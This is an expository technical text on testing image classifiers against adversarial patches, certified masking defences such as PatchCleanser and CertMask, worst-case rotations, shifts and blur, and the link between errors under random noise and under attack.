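Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. With a grey square added to each image it gets 76 right, with a noise square 72, and with the patch 30. Covering part of the image and introducing the square's edges accounts for four of the lost correct answers, filling the square with an arbitrary busy pattern accounts for four more, and optimising the pattern accounts for the other 42. Without the grey and noise squares for comparison, the tester might attribute all 50 to the optimisation.

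In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of adversarial patches and randomly generated ones on 127 models. They trained ten adversarial patches, each 50 pixels square and aimed at a different class, to fool AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They then pasted the patches onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs at random positions and angles.

A model's accuracy on clean images closely predicted its accuracy with random patches, but was a weaker predictor with optimised patches. Adversarially trained models in particular did better with optimised patches than their clean accuracy suggested. A test with only random patches would not have shown this difference. The comparison didn't include a plain square, so it can't separate the effect of covering part of the image from that of adding a busy pattern.

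The table shows results for some of the models under the optimised patches. The losses are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Correct answers lost | Gave the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to train the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 59% | 43.1% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 41% | 10.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 33% | 9.0% |
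| An adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 24% | 0.3% |
| A network trained on much more data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 8% | 0.8% |

Pintor and colleagues call the last column the success rate. By that measure, patches almost never succeed against the adversarially trained network, yet it lost about a quarter of its correct answers. Anyone reporting patch results should specify whether "success" means any error or only the error the attacker chose.

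Karmon and colleagues fitted a patch to one image, then moved it by a single pixel. The network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The moved patch had the same colours and hid almost exactly the same area, so covering part of the image can't explain the errors that this kind of patch causes.

### Patches that are hard to see

Adversarial patches can be hard to notice. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) make them by altering the pixels already in the image. Their program first looks for a place that influences the classifier's output but has enough texture to hide a change. It then alters the brightness of the pixels while trying to preserve their basic colour, with a penalty for changes that people would notice.

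Each patch was 84 pixels square, covered 14% of the image and was fitted to one photograph. The patches made four classifiers label 99.1% to 99.6% of ImageNet images as "toaster". The patched areas had a structural similarity of 0.90 to 0.98 to the originals, so the patches hid very little of what was beneath them, and their success must come almost entirely from optimisation.

Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of clean and attacked images and asked which was which, with "both look clean" as one of the options. They identified the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% when the attack was a version of PGD confined to a patch and limited to 16/255. All 28 had a background in machine learning, so other people would probably notice even fewer.

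The patches also got past six defences designed to find and remove patches, with success rates between 78.6% and 100%. Patches made by Brown and colleagues' method succeeded at most 46.8% of the time against the same defences. Some of these defences look for the area where the classifier's attention is greatest, because Brown and colleagues had suggested that patches work by being more "salient" than real objects. Karmon and colleagues had already found evidence against this explanation. In about 70% of Dutta and Zhang's images, the point of greatest attention was outside the patch.

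The main attack needs full access to the model. A black-box version used a substitute model and 12,000 queries. It caused errors on 89% to 97% of images across five networks, but any wrong answer counted as a success.

### Patches combined with noise

A camera that photographs a patch may also add noise to the image. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied Pintor and colleagues' patches to 5,000 images and then added Gaussian, shot or impulse noise at severity 2. The table shows the results for two of the ten classifiers they tested.

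| Measure | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy with patch | 29.8% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy with patch and Gaussian noise | 3.4% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy with patch and impulse noise | 1.6% | 62.8% |
| Success rate with patch | 46.1% | 0.7% |
| Success rate with patch and Gaussian noise | 78.3% | 4.1% |
| Success rate with patch and impulse noise | 77.2% | 5.7% |

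Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise makes patches more effective on every architecture. But they didn't report the classifiers' accuracy with noise alone, so it isn't clear how much of the added loss of accuracy comes from the noise itself.

They also don't define success. It must mean that the classifier gave the patch's target class, because AlexNet lost 87% of its correct answers to the patches while the success rate was only 26%. With this definition, the missing control matters less for ResNet-18. The success rate is averaged over ten patches, each with a different target. Without a patch, a noisy image gets one answer, which can match at most one of the ten targets, so noise alone could produce an average success rate of no more than 10%. The rise from 46% to 78% is much larger than that, so noise does help these patches against ResNet-18. One likely reason is that it obscures the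 object more than it obscures the patch's strong pattern.

The same argument doesn't work for ViT-B/16, whose highest success rate, 5.7%, is below the 10% limit. Noise could also explain nearly all of its extra loss of accuracy. With the patch alone, the model kept 97% of its correct answers. If the two effects were independent, an accuracy of about 70% under Gaussian noise alone would account for the 68.2% in the table. To settle the question, a tester would need to measure accuracy on clean images, with noise only, with the patch only, and with both.

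These patches were trained on three convolutional networks, so their low success rate against ViT-B/16 also doesn't show that transformers resist patches in general. Kumar and Agarwal report a success rate of 0.7% without noise against Swin-Tiny, another transformer. Dutta and Zhang used Brown and colleagues' method to train patches on Swin-Tiny itself and reached 99.8%, although their patches were also nearly three times as large in area.

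Kumar and Agarwal also trained detectors for patches. On ImageNet, the detector that did best on patches seen in training averaged 99% accuracy on them, while the one they recommend for new patches averaged only 76.9% on patches it had not seen.

### A guarantee from two rounds of masking

Testing particular patches can't rule out a better patch that nobody has tried. Certified testing instead looks for images on which no patch of a given size can succeed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this with a defence that covers parts of the image with plain masks and works with any classifier.

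It starts with a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side,

step between masks = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

mask width = p + step − 1.

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with six positions per side, the step is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. The defence then works as follows:

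1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify the results.
3. If all the answers with that first mask agree with its original answer, return that answer. Otherwise, try the next mask that disagreed.
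4. If none passes, return the majority answer from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a panda as a toaster. The defence tries 36 masks, one at a time. One mask covers the whole patch, and the classifier answers "panda". The other 35 leave at least part of the patch visible, and it answers "toaster", so a simple vote would choose "toaster". In the second round, the defence keeps the mask that gave "panda" and adds each of the others in turn. The classifier still answers "panda" every time because the patch is already hidden, so the defence returns "panda".

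This is guaranteed to work if the classifier gives the right answer on the clean image under every possible pair of masks, including two masks in the same place. When that condition holds, the defence can't return a wrong answer at any stage:

- If all the first-round answers agree, they must be right, because at least one mask has hidden the patch.
- If the defence keeps a mask that doesn't hide the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and give the right answer. A wrong answer therefore can't be unanimous in the second round.
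- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch must have disagreed with it. That mask passes the second round, so the defence never falls back on the wrong majority.

The tester can check the condition without making any patches. With 36 masks, each image takes 666 runs of the classifier, 36 with one mask and 630 with a different pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. It is a lower bound on the defended model's accuracy under any patch within the assumed limits, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An image that fails the check may still be safe.

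On ImageNet, a vision transformer defended with PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the approach to multi-label images, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

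Accuracy under pairs of plain masks gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy under every possible patch of the assumed size, which is an unusually direct link between a simple test and an attack. The guarantee applies only with the defence added, because a patch can still fool the classifier without the masks.

It also depends on how well the classifier handles masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinarily trained traffic-sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. Training the classifiers to handle masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

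### What the guarantee assumes

The defender has to assume an upper limit on the patch's size. In the example above, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 doesn't fit completely under either, so one extra pixel of width voids the guarantee. Overestimating the size is safe but lowers the certified accuracy, because larger masks hide more of the object. The table shows how the certified accuracy on ImageNet depends on what the attacker may use.

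| Attacker's limit | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any one rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

Xiang and colleagues used only 500 images for the last two rows. On those images, the certified accuracy against a single 2% square was 63.2%. Dividing the same area between two patches lowered it by about 17 percentage points.

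*MRCert* (2026) distinguishes certified recovery, which returns the right answer, from certified detection, which only raises a warning when a masked copy gets a different answer from the original. Xiang and colleagues tested a detection method called Minority Reports, which uses one round of masks, and certified up to 74.3% of images against a 2% patch. This higher figure comes with a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can make such a system raise warnings constantly and never give an answer.

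### CertMask

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to recover the right answer with a single round of masks. They assume one patch of known size in an unknown place, and arrange overlapping masks so that several of them, usually six, each cover the whole patch. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

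With a vision transformer on ImageNet, CertMask has a reported certified accuracy of 75.5% against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser. Part of the gain probably comes from hiding less of the image, since CertMask applies one 48-pixel mask at a time and PatchCleanser applies two 64-pixel masks.

However, the two figures don't have equally strong support. Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks will cover the patch, but not that their voting rule will then return the right answer. Suppose the six masks that cover a patch give "panda" and nearly all the others give "toaster". If the attacker designs the patch so that one more masked image also gives "panda", then "panda" appears seven times instead of six. Unless another class appears exactly six times, the defence falls back on the majority and returns "toaster".

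Without a proof that rules out such cases, the 75.5% is not a guaranteed minimum, unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for Minority Reports, which also uses one round of masks but guarantees only that it will detect a patch.

Lyu and colleagues also describe CertMask as faster than PatchCleanser, because its running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask needs many more masks. By their formula, covering a 32-pixel patch six times with 48-pixel masks takes at least 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and so 1,176 classifier runs per image. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs only 36 runs when all the answers agree, and at most 666 if it doesn't repeat any pair of masks.

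## Searching for the worst shift, rotation or blur

Corruptions and attacks differ in the kind of change, such as adding noise or rotating the picture, and in whether the tester draws the change at random or searches for one that causes an error. A tester can vary each of these separately.

| Kind of change | Drawn at random | Chosen by search |
|---|---|---|
| Small additions to each pixel value | Gaussian noise | PGD or Square Attack |
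| Rotation of the whole image | A random angle between −30° and 30° | Any angle in that range that causes an error |

PGD differs from random blur in two ways: it alters pixels individually, and it searches for a change that makes the classifier fail. Either difference could explain why a classifier's accuracy is lower under PGD. Searching for the worst rotation, shift or blur helps separate the two, because accuracy under the worst blur, for example, can be compared with accuracy under random blur, where only the search differs.

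### The worst of several tries

Suppose a random rotation fools a classifier on a given photograph 5% of the time. The chance that ten independent rotations all leave the answer correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one of them causes an error about 40% of the time. A worst-of-k test tries k random changes on each image and counts the image as correct only if the classifier is right every time:

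worst-of-k accuracy = average over images of (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the share of random changes that cause an error on that image.

The error rate after a search depends on how errors are spread across images, as well as on the average error rate. If every image has a 5% chance of being misclassified at a random angle, trying ten random angles raises the error rate from 5% to 40%. If the classifier fails on the same 5% of images at every angle and never on the rest, the error rate stays at 5% however many angles the tester tries.

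In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured the average and the worst case for rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They filled the empty areas with black. In their most thorough search, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts.

| Test | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
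|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.0% | 92.6% |
| One random change | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 47.8% | 20.1% |
| Worst of 775 on a grid | 31.4% | 2.8% |

Ten tries cut the accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 63.4% to 47.8%. If all the photographs were equally vulnerable, it would have fallen to about 1%, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the images.

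The gradient search did no better than a single random draw. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from many starting points when it changed pixel values. But for rotations and shifts, the loss has many small peaks, and a search that follows the slope gets stuck on them. Testing only the largest rotation isn't enough, because angles that fool a classifier often have harmless ones between them. A grid search is practical because there are only three numbers to choose. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

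Rotating or shifting an image also pushes part of it out of the frame. To check whether this explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible. The accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on bordered images still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% on the grid, so missing content can't be the main cause.

Training against pixel attacks gave little protection against rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 6.0% worst-case accuracy on the grid, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary network on random rotations and shifts. On ImageNet, training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under one random change from 63.4% to 68.6%, but raised worst-case accuracy on the grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%.

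### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often by keeping only every second value. If the values vary too quickly across the image, the result depends on where the sampling starts. This is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how a one-pixel shift can change the output of max-pooling, a common way to shrink an image. In this example, max-pooling keeps the larger value in each pair of pixels, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, the pairs change and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern is the same. If the row moves two pixels from its original position, the average is 0.5 again.

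Each time a network halves the image's resolution, it doubles the shift needed to line up the samples again. A network that does this five times is guaranteed to give the same answer only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's prediction. They fixed the shift in advance, so it is a corruption by the definition used here. On ordinary crops of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the shift changed three networks' predictions 6% to 7% of the time. When Azulay and Weiss shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the rate was 18% to 20% for the same networks and 29% for a different copy of ResNet-50.

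Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly positioned crops makes a network robust to small shifts mainly for images that resemble the training photographs, which usually show the object large and near the centre. Small shifts almost never changed the networks' predictions on the most typical images, but did so up to about 30% of the time on the least typical.

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. In Zhang's example, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ makes the average 0.75 in both positions. Adding such blurs to a ResNet-50 made its predictions agree across random shifts 2.1 percentage points more often and lowered its mean corruption error from 76.4 to 73.4. But in Azulay and Weiss's test with shrunken photographs, the predictions of networks with these blurs still changed about 15% of the time.

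One reason is that the thresholds inside a network can bring aliasing back. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and sampling produce 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of a pattern and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the next. Both rows add up to 8. If the next step removes everything below 5, nothing remains of the first row, but the 6 in the second row remains. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the threshold step as well as adding blurs.

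### Small shifts in newer models

Vision transformers have a similar weakness, because a shift changes which pixels fall into each patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Its accuracy was 82.0% on clean images and 70.9% under the worst shift. They then rebuilt the network to suppress aliasing at every stage, which raised worst-case accuracy to 81.3% and barely changed clean accuracy (81.8%). This is good evidence that aliasing caused most of the accuracy loss under shifts. Training the rebuilt network took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

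These shifts were circular, so pixels leaving one side of the image reappeared on the other. A repair designed for one kind of shift can work less well on others. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a sampling method that keeps the prediction exactly the same under circular shifts by whole pixels. In Michaeli and Soudry's experiments, a transformer with this method had 81.3% accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift and 78.2% when half-pixel shifts were allowed.

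When a camera turns, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this on 1,000 ImageNet images by moving the crop within a larger photograph. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
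| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so for this kind of change the random test predicted which models would do best under search. But it greatly understated how often predictions changed, especially for larger shifts. Training on web-scale data didn't guarantee stability. OpenCLIP, trained on two billion images, did no better than ResNet-50, although Shifman and Weiss used a different method to turn its features into a class, which may partly explain the result.

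They also report that a one-pixel shift can significantly alter the representation of about 40% of images in the best models. They measured this by checking whether the most similar image in a collection, judged by the model's internal features, stayed the same after the shift. The predicted class changed much less often.

Multimodal models also change their answers after small shifts. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small multimodal model, on multiple-choice questions about images. Shifting the image changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, but 16.8% of images had at least one shift that changed it. Accuracy alone would have hidden most of these changes, because 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct. Across all the perturbations tested, 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer, but some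 perturbations added misleading text such as "Answer is X".

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that multimodal models handle rotation and scaling best on real photographs and much worse on sketches and unfamiliar scripts. This resembles the earlier finding that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in familiar kinds of image.

### Optimised blur and distortion

A blur has more adjustable numbers than a rotation, so a grid search soon becomes impractical. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a gradient attack to adjust the blur kernel. NAPPure is a defence that tries to undo such changes before classification, but the researchers also attacked undefended classifiers.

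For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs, the attack started with a 5 × 5 kernel whose weights were all 0.04. It could change each weight by up to 0.025. Limiting the changes to the weights keeps the result close to a blur, whereas an ℓ∞ limit on the pixel changes would exclude most visible blurs.

They also optimised a distortion that can move each pixel by a different amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move by similar amounts. Each pixel could move at most 3 pixels in each direction for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 pixels for the other two collections. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended classifiers on 512 images from each collection.

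| Images | Clean | Optimised blur | Optimised distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 95.1% | 57.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 75.8% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

Nan and colleagues don't report accuracy under the equal-weight blur that the attack started from. A 5 × 5 average removes a lot of detail from such small images, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from ordinary blurring rather than the search. A tester should measure accuracy under the starting blur and under some random kernels within the same limits.

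The limits also allow changes other than blurring. They don't require the weights to add up to 1, so the attack may be able to darken or brighten the image. For ImageNet, the weights of the 15 × 15 kernel started at 0.0044, so changing them by 0.025 can make them negative. A negative weight subtracts nearby pixels instead of averaging them.

Resistance to one kind of change found by search again poorly predicted resistance to another. DiffPure, an earlier defence that uses an image generator to clean up attacked pictures, kept 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack but only 23.1% under optimised distortion.

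### Combined corruptions

A photo can be both blurry and noisy, but ImageNet-C applies only one corruption to each image. A classifier might classify images correctly with either blur or noise at severity 3, yet fail when both are present at severity 2. With many corruptions and finely adjustable severities, there are too many combinations to test them all.

In *Robustness Assessment for Image Classification Systems to Combined Common Corruptions*, Wang, Lu and Cheng (2026) search the possible severities for the boundary where the classifier's prediction changes. They record the shortest distance from the clean image to this boundary, which is a worst-case measure, and the average distance, which is closer to an ordinary corruption score. They find that combining corruptions can cause errors with less damage to the image. They also find that an image's robustness is roughly proportional to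 the classifier's confidence, so low-confidence images may be a good place to start a search.

Nan and colleagues tried a stronger combination on the traffic signs, optimising blur, distortion, a patch and small pixel changes together. They reduced the limit on each change to keep the signs recognisable, but the undefended classifier's accuracy still fell to 12.7%.

### Searching over realistic scene edits

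Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, extended the search to a photograph's background, weather, materials and colours. A language model suggests edits, an image generator makes them, and the classifier's scores determine which ones to keep and combine. With at most 100 queries per image, the search fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 77.9% to 97.7% of images. Successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 9.1 queries on average. Verifying that the original label still applies is harder after such an edit than after a small rotation. The language model that suggested the edits also judged whether the main object had survived, so it could miss its own mistakes. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the suggestions named another ImageNet class, and Song and colleagues counted the attack as a failure if the classifier chose that class. This rule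 would miss cases where a new background made an ImageNet class such as "seashore" or "alp" a reasonable answer, but the suggestion never named it. People should check a random sample of the successful edits before treating the success rate as an error rate.

### Reporting a search

A worst-case score means little unless it is reported with the range of changes and the number tried. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network had a worst-case accuracy of 47.8% when ten changes were tried and 31.4% when 775 were tried. Before running the classifier, the tester should check that people can still name the object at the extremes of the range, and then fix the range.

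The report should give average accuracy beside worst-case accuracy, measured on the same images and over the same range of changes. For that network, a full entry would state that with rotations up to 30° and shifts up to 24 pixels on 299-pixel images, and empty areas filled with black, accuracy was 76.0% on clean images, 63.4% after one random change, 47.8% under the worst of ten changes, and 31.4% under the worst of 775 on a grid. For blur or distortion, where no grid can cover the range, the entry should also give the search method, the number of steps and restarts, and the accuracy at the starting point.

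## Comparing errors in noise with errors under attack

For a linear classifier, an exact formula relates the error rate in random noise to the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified input. Many real networks approximately follow this formula, but it doesn't cover blur, contrast changes or masking.

### Noise near a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses a class by the sign of the total, w · x + b. The images with a total of zero form its decision boundary, which is flat, like a plane in ordinary space. For a correctly classified image x₀, the errors are all on the far side of this boundary, and the nearest one is at an ℓ2 distance of

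d = |w · x₀ + b| / ‖w‖.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image some distance along the shortest route to the boundary. That movement is a normal random number with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noise causes an error if it moves the image towards the boundary by more than d, which has probability

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for d gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use:

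d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here μ is the share of noisy copies of one photograph that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is less than one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive. Ford and colleagues note that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard made this observation earlier in *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* (2016).

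If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at σ√n for an image with n colour values.

| Image | Colour values | Nearest error | Typical noisy copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values only | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.23 | 5.54 | 24 |
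| 224 pixels square | 150,528 | 0.23 | 38.8 | 167 |

The noise moves the larger images much farther than their distance from the decision boundary, but they rarely cross it because almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An attack moves an image directly toward the boundary.

The error at distance 0.23 is well inside the standard CIFAR-10 attack limit of ℓ2 0.5. A linear classifier has no error within 0.5 only if its error rate at σ = 0.1 is below Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of millions of noisy copies of each photograph. A moderate error rate in noise can therefore reveal a weakness to attacks, but an ordinary noise test uses too few copies to rule one out.

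The formula also needs a separate error rate for each photograph, because the errors in a test set may be concentrated in a few photographs.

### How close real networks come

Neural networks' decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error and measured its distance d. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained with noise, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Most results were close to the line d = 2.33σ. The network trained on attacked images departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were farther away than expected from its error rate in noise.

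Each point on the graphs is a median over 50 images, so the agreement holds for typical images but may not hold for every image. PGD also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

The prediction can be rough, as two images show. The classifier labelled 0.21% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image "frog" at σ = 0.04. From that rate, the formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.115, and an attack found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.) For the panda picture described earlier, the classifier labelled one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle", which implies an error at 0.25. A targeted attack found one at 0.19.

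But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an image classified as "indri" only 0.024 from the panda photograph. If the boundary of the "indri" region were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Either the network labelled many more noisy pandas "indri" than "miniature poodle", or the boundary curves away from the photograph on both sides of the nearest error.

### What geometry guarantees for noisy images

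A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is less than one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula. Many different error sets can contain 1% of the noisy copies. By the theorem, a flat boundary keeps the other 99% as far from an error as possible, and any other shape leaves more of them close to an error.

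The theorem bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error, not the distance from the clean image. In principle, a classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies are between 5.4 and 5.7 from the original, and this classifier would misclassify only the 1% or so that fall beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's bound of 0.23, but the clean image would have no error closer than 5.71. No real network is known to behave like this. The evidence for errors close to clean images therefore comes from the experiments, not from the theorem.

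Ford and colleagues also ran PGD from noisy images on five networks to estimate the distance to the nearest error. The distances were already close to the maximum the theorem allows, so errors could be much farther from noisy images only if the networks made fewer errors in noise. At σ = 0.6, for example, a typical noisy image can be 5.0 from the nearest error only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵.

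### Using noise to check a defence

Noise can help expose gradient masking, because a noise test doesn't use the gradient. Ford and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise to test several published defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, denoising, and random resizing and padding. Other researchers had already shown that these defences hid the gradient without removing the errors. None of the defences improved accuracy in noise either, so their developers could have seen a warning sign by running this simple test.

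The same idea works for a single model. A tester can find the σ that causes 1% errors on a photograph, multiply it by 2.33 to predict the distance to the nearest error, and compare this with the nearest error that PGD finds. If PGD finds errors only at many times the predicted distance, the attack has probably failed. A thousand noisy copies of the photograph are enough to estimate σ, because an error rate of 0.7% or 1.3% instead of 1% changes the predicted distance by only about 5%.

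The check can also give a false alarm. The handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ changes, but Ford and colleagues found it less accurate than an ordinary classifier under most kinds of noise.

| Random change to the digits | Ordinary classifier | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise, density 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
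| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Smooth random distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the classifier learned to threshold each pixel to black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, no change of up to 0.3 can push a black pixel (0) or a white one (1) across it. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels across, which is dozens of pixels in a digit image. The sharp step at the threshold breaks the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat.

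Even here, the noise result was a useful warning, because Square Attack later broke the same classifier with an ℓ2 budget.

### Noise and attacks of equal size

The noise in these experiments is much larger than the attacks. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares the two at equal size. On a ResNet-50, even the worst of 700,000 random changes per image caused far fewer errors than an attack, except when the allowed change was large.

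Rossolini then mixed noise with the attack to see how closely a random change must follow it to cause an error. Let v be the direction of the attack, scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, and let z be a list of standard normal numbers, one for each of the D colour values. The mixed change is

ξ = κv + z,

rescaled to the size of the attack. The concentration factor κ sets how strongly the noise leans towards the attack. (It has nothing to do with the κ used earlier for error consistency.) At κ = 0 the change is pure noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. On average, the cosine of the angle between them is about κ/√(D + κ²).

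Rossolini's reference value is the fourth root of D, which is between 19 and 20 for a 224-pixel image. At that value, the cosine is 0.05 and the angle is about 87 degrees, so the change is still almost entirely random. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 256 random draws for each. DN is Rossolini's attack, which averages the gradient over noisy copies to look for directions that still work when noise disturbs them.

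| Attack | Budget | Attack success rate | Errors at the reference κ | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 100.0% | 1.5% | 244 |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| DN | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| PGD, 20 steps | ℓ2 1.0 | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
| FGSM | ℓ2 1.0 | 80.1% | 11.7% | 39 |
| DN | ℓ2 1.0 | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |

PGD made the network misclassify nearly every image at 4/255, but changes loosely aligned with the perturbation it found caused errors only 1.5% of the time. Changes loosely aligned with FGSM's perturbation caused errors about six times as often, even though FGSM is the weaker attack.

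The ℓ∞ rows exaggerate the difference between noise and attack. Among 150,528 normal random numbers, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Rescaling the noise until its largest value is 4/255 therefore leaves most values far smaller and gives an ℓ2 length of only about 1.3, whereas an attack with the same ℓ∞ budget can reach up to 6.1. The ℓ2 rows make a fairer comparison, and the PGD figure in those rows is 5.3%.

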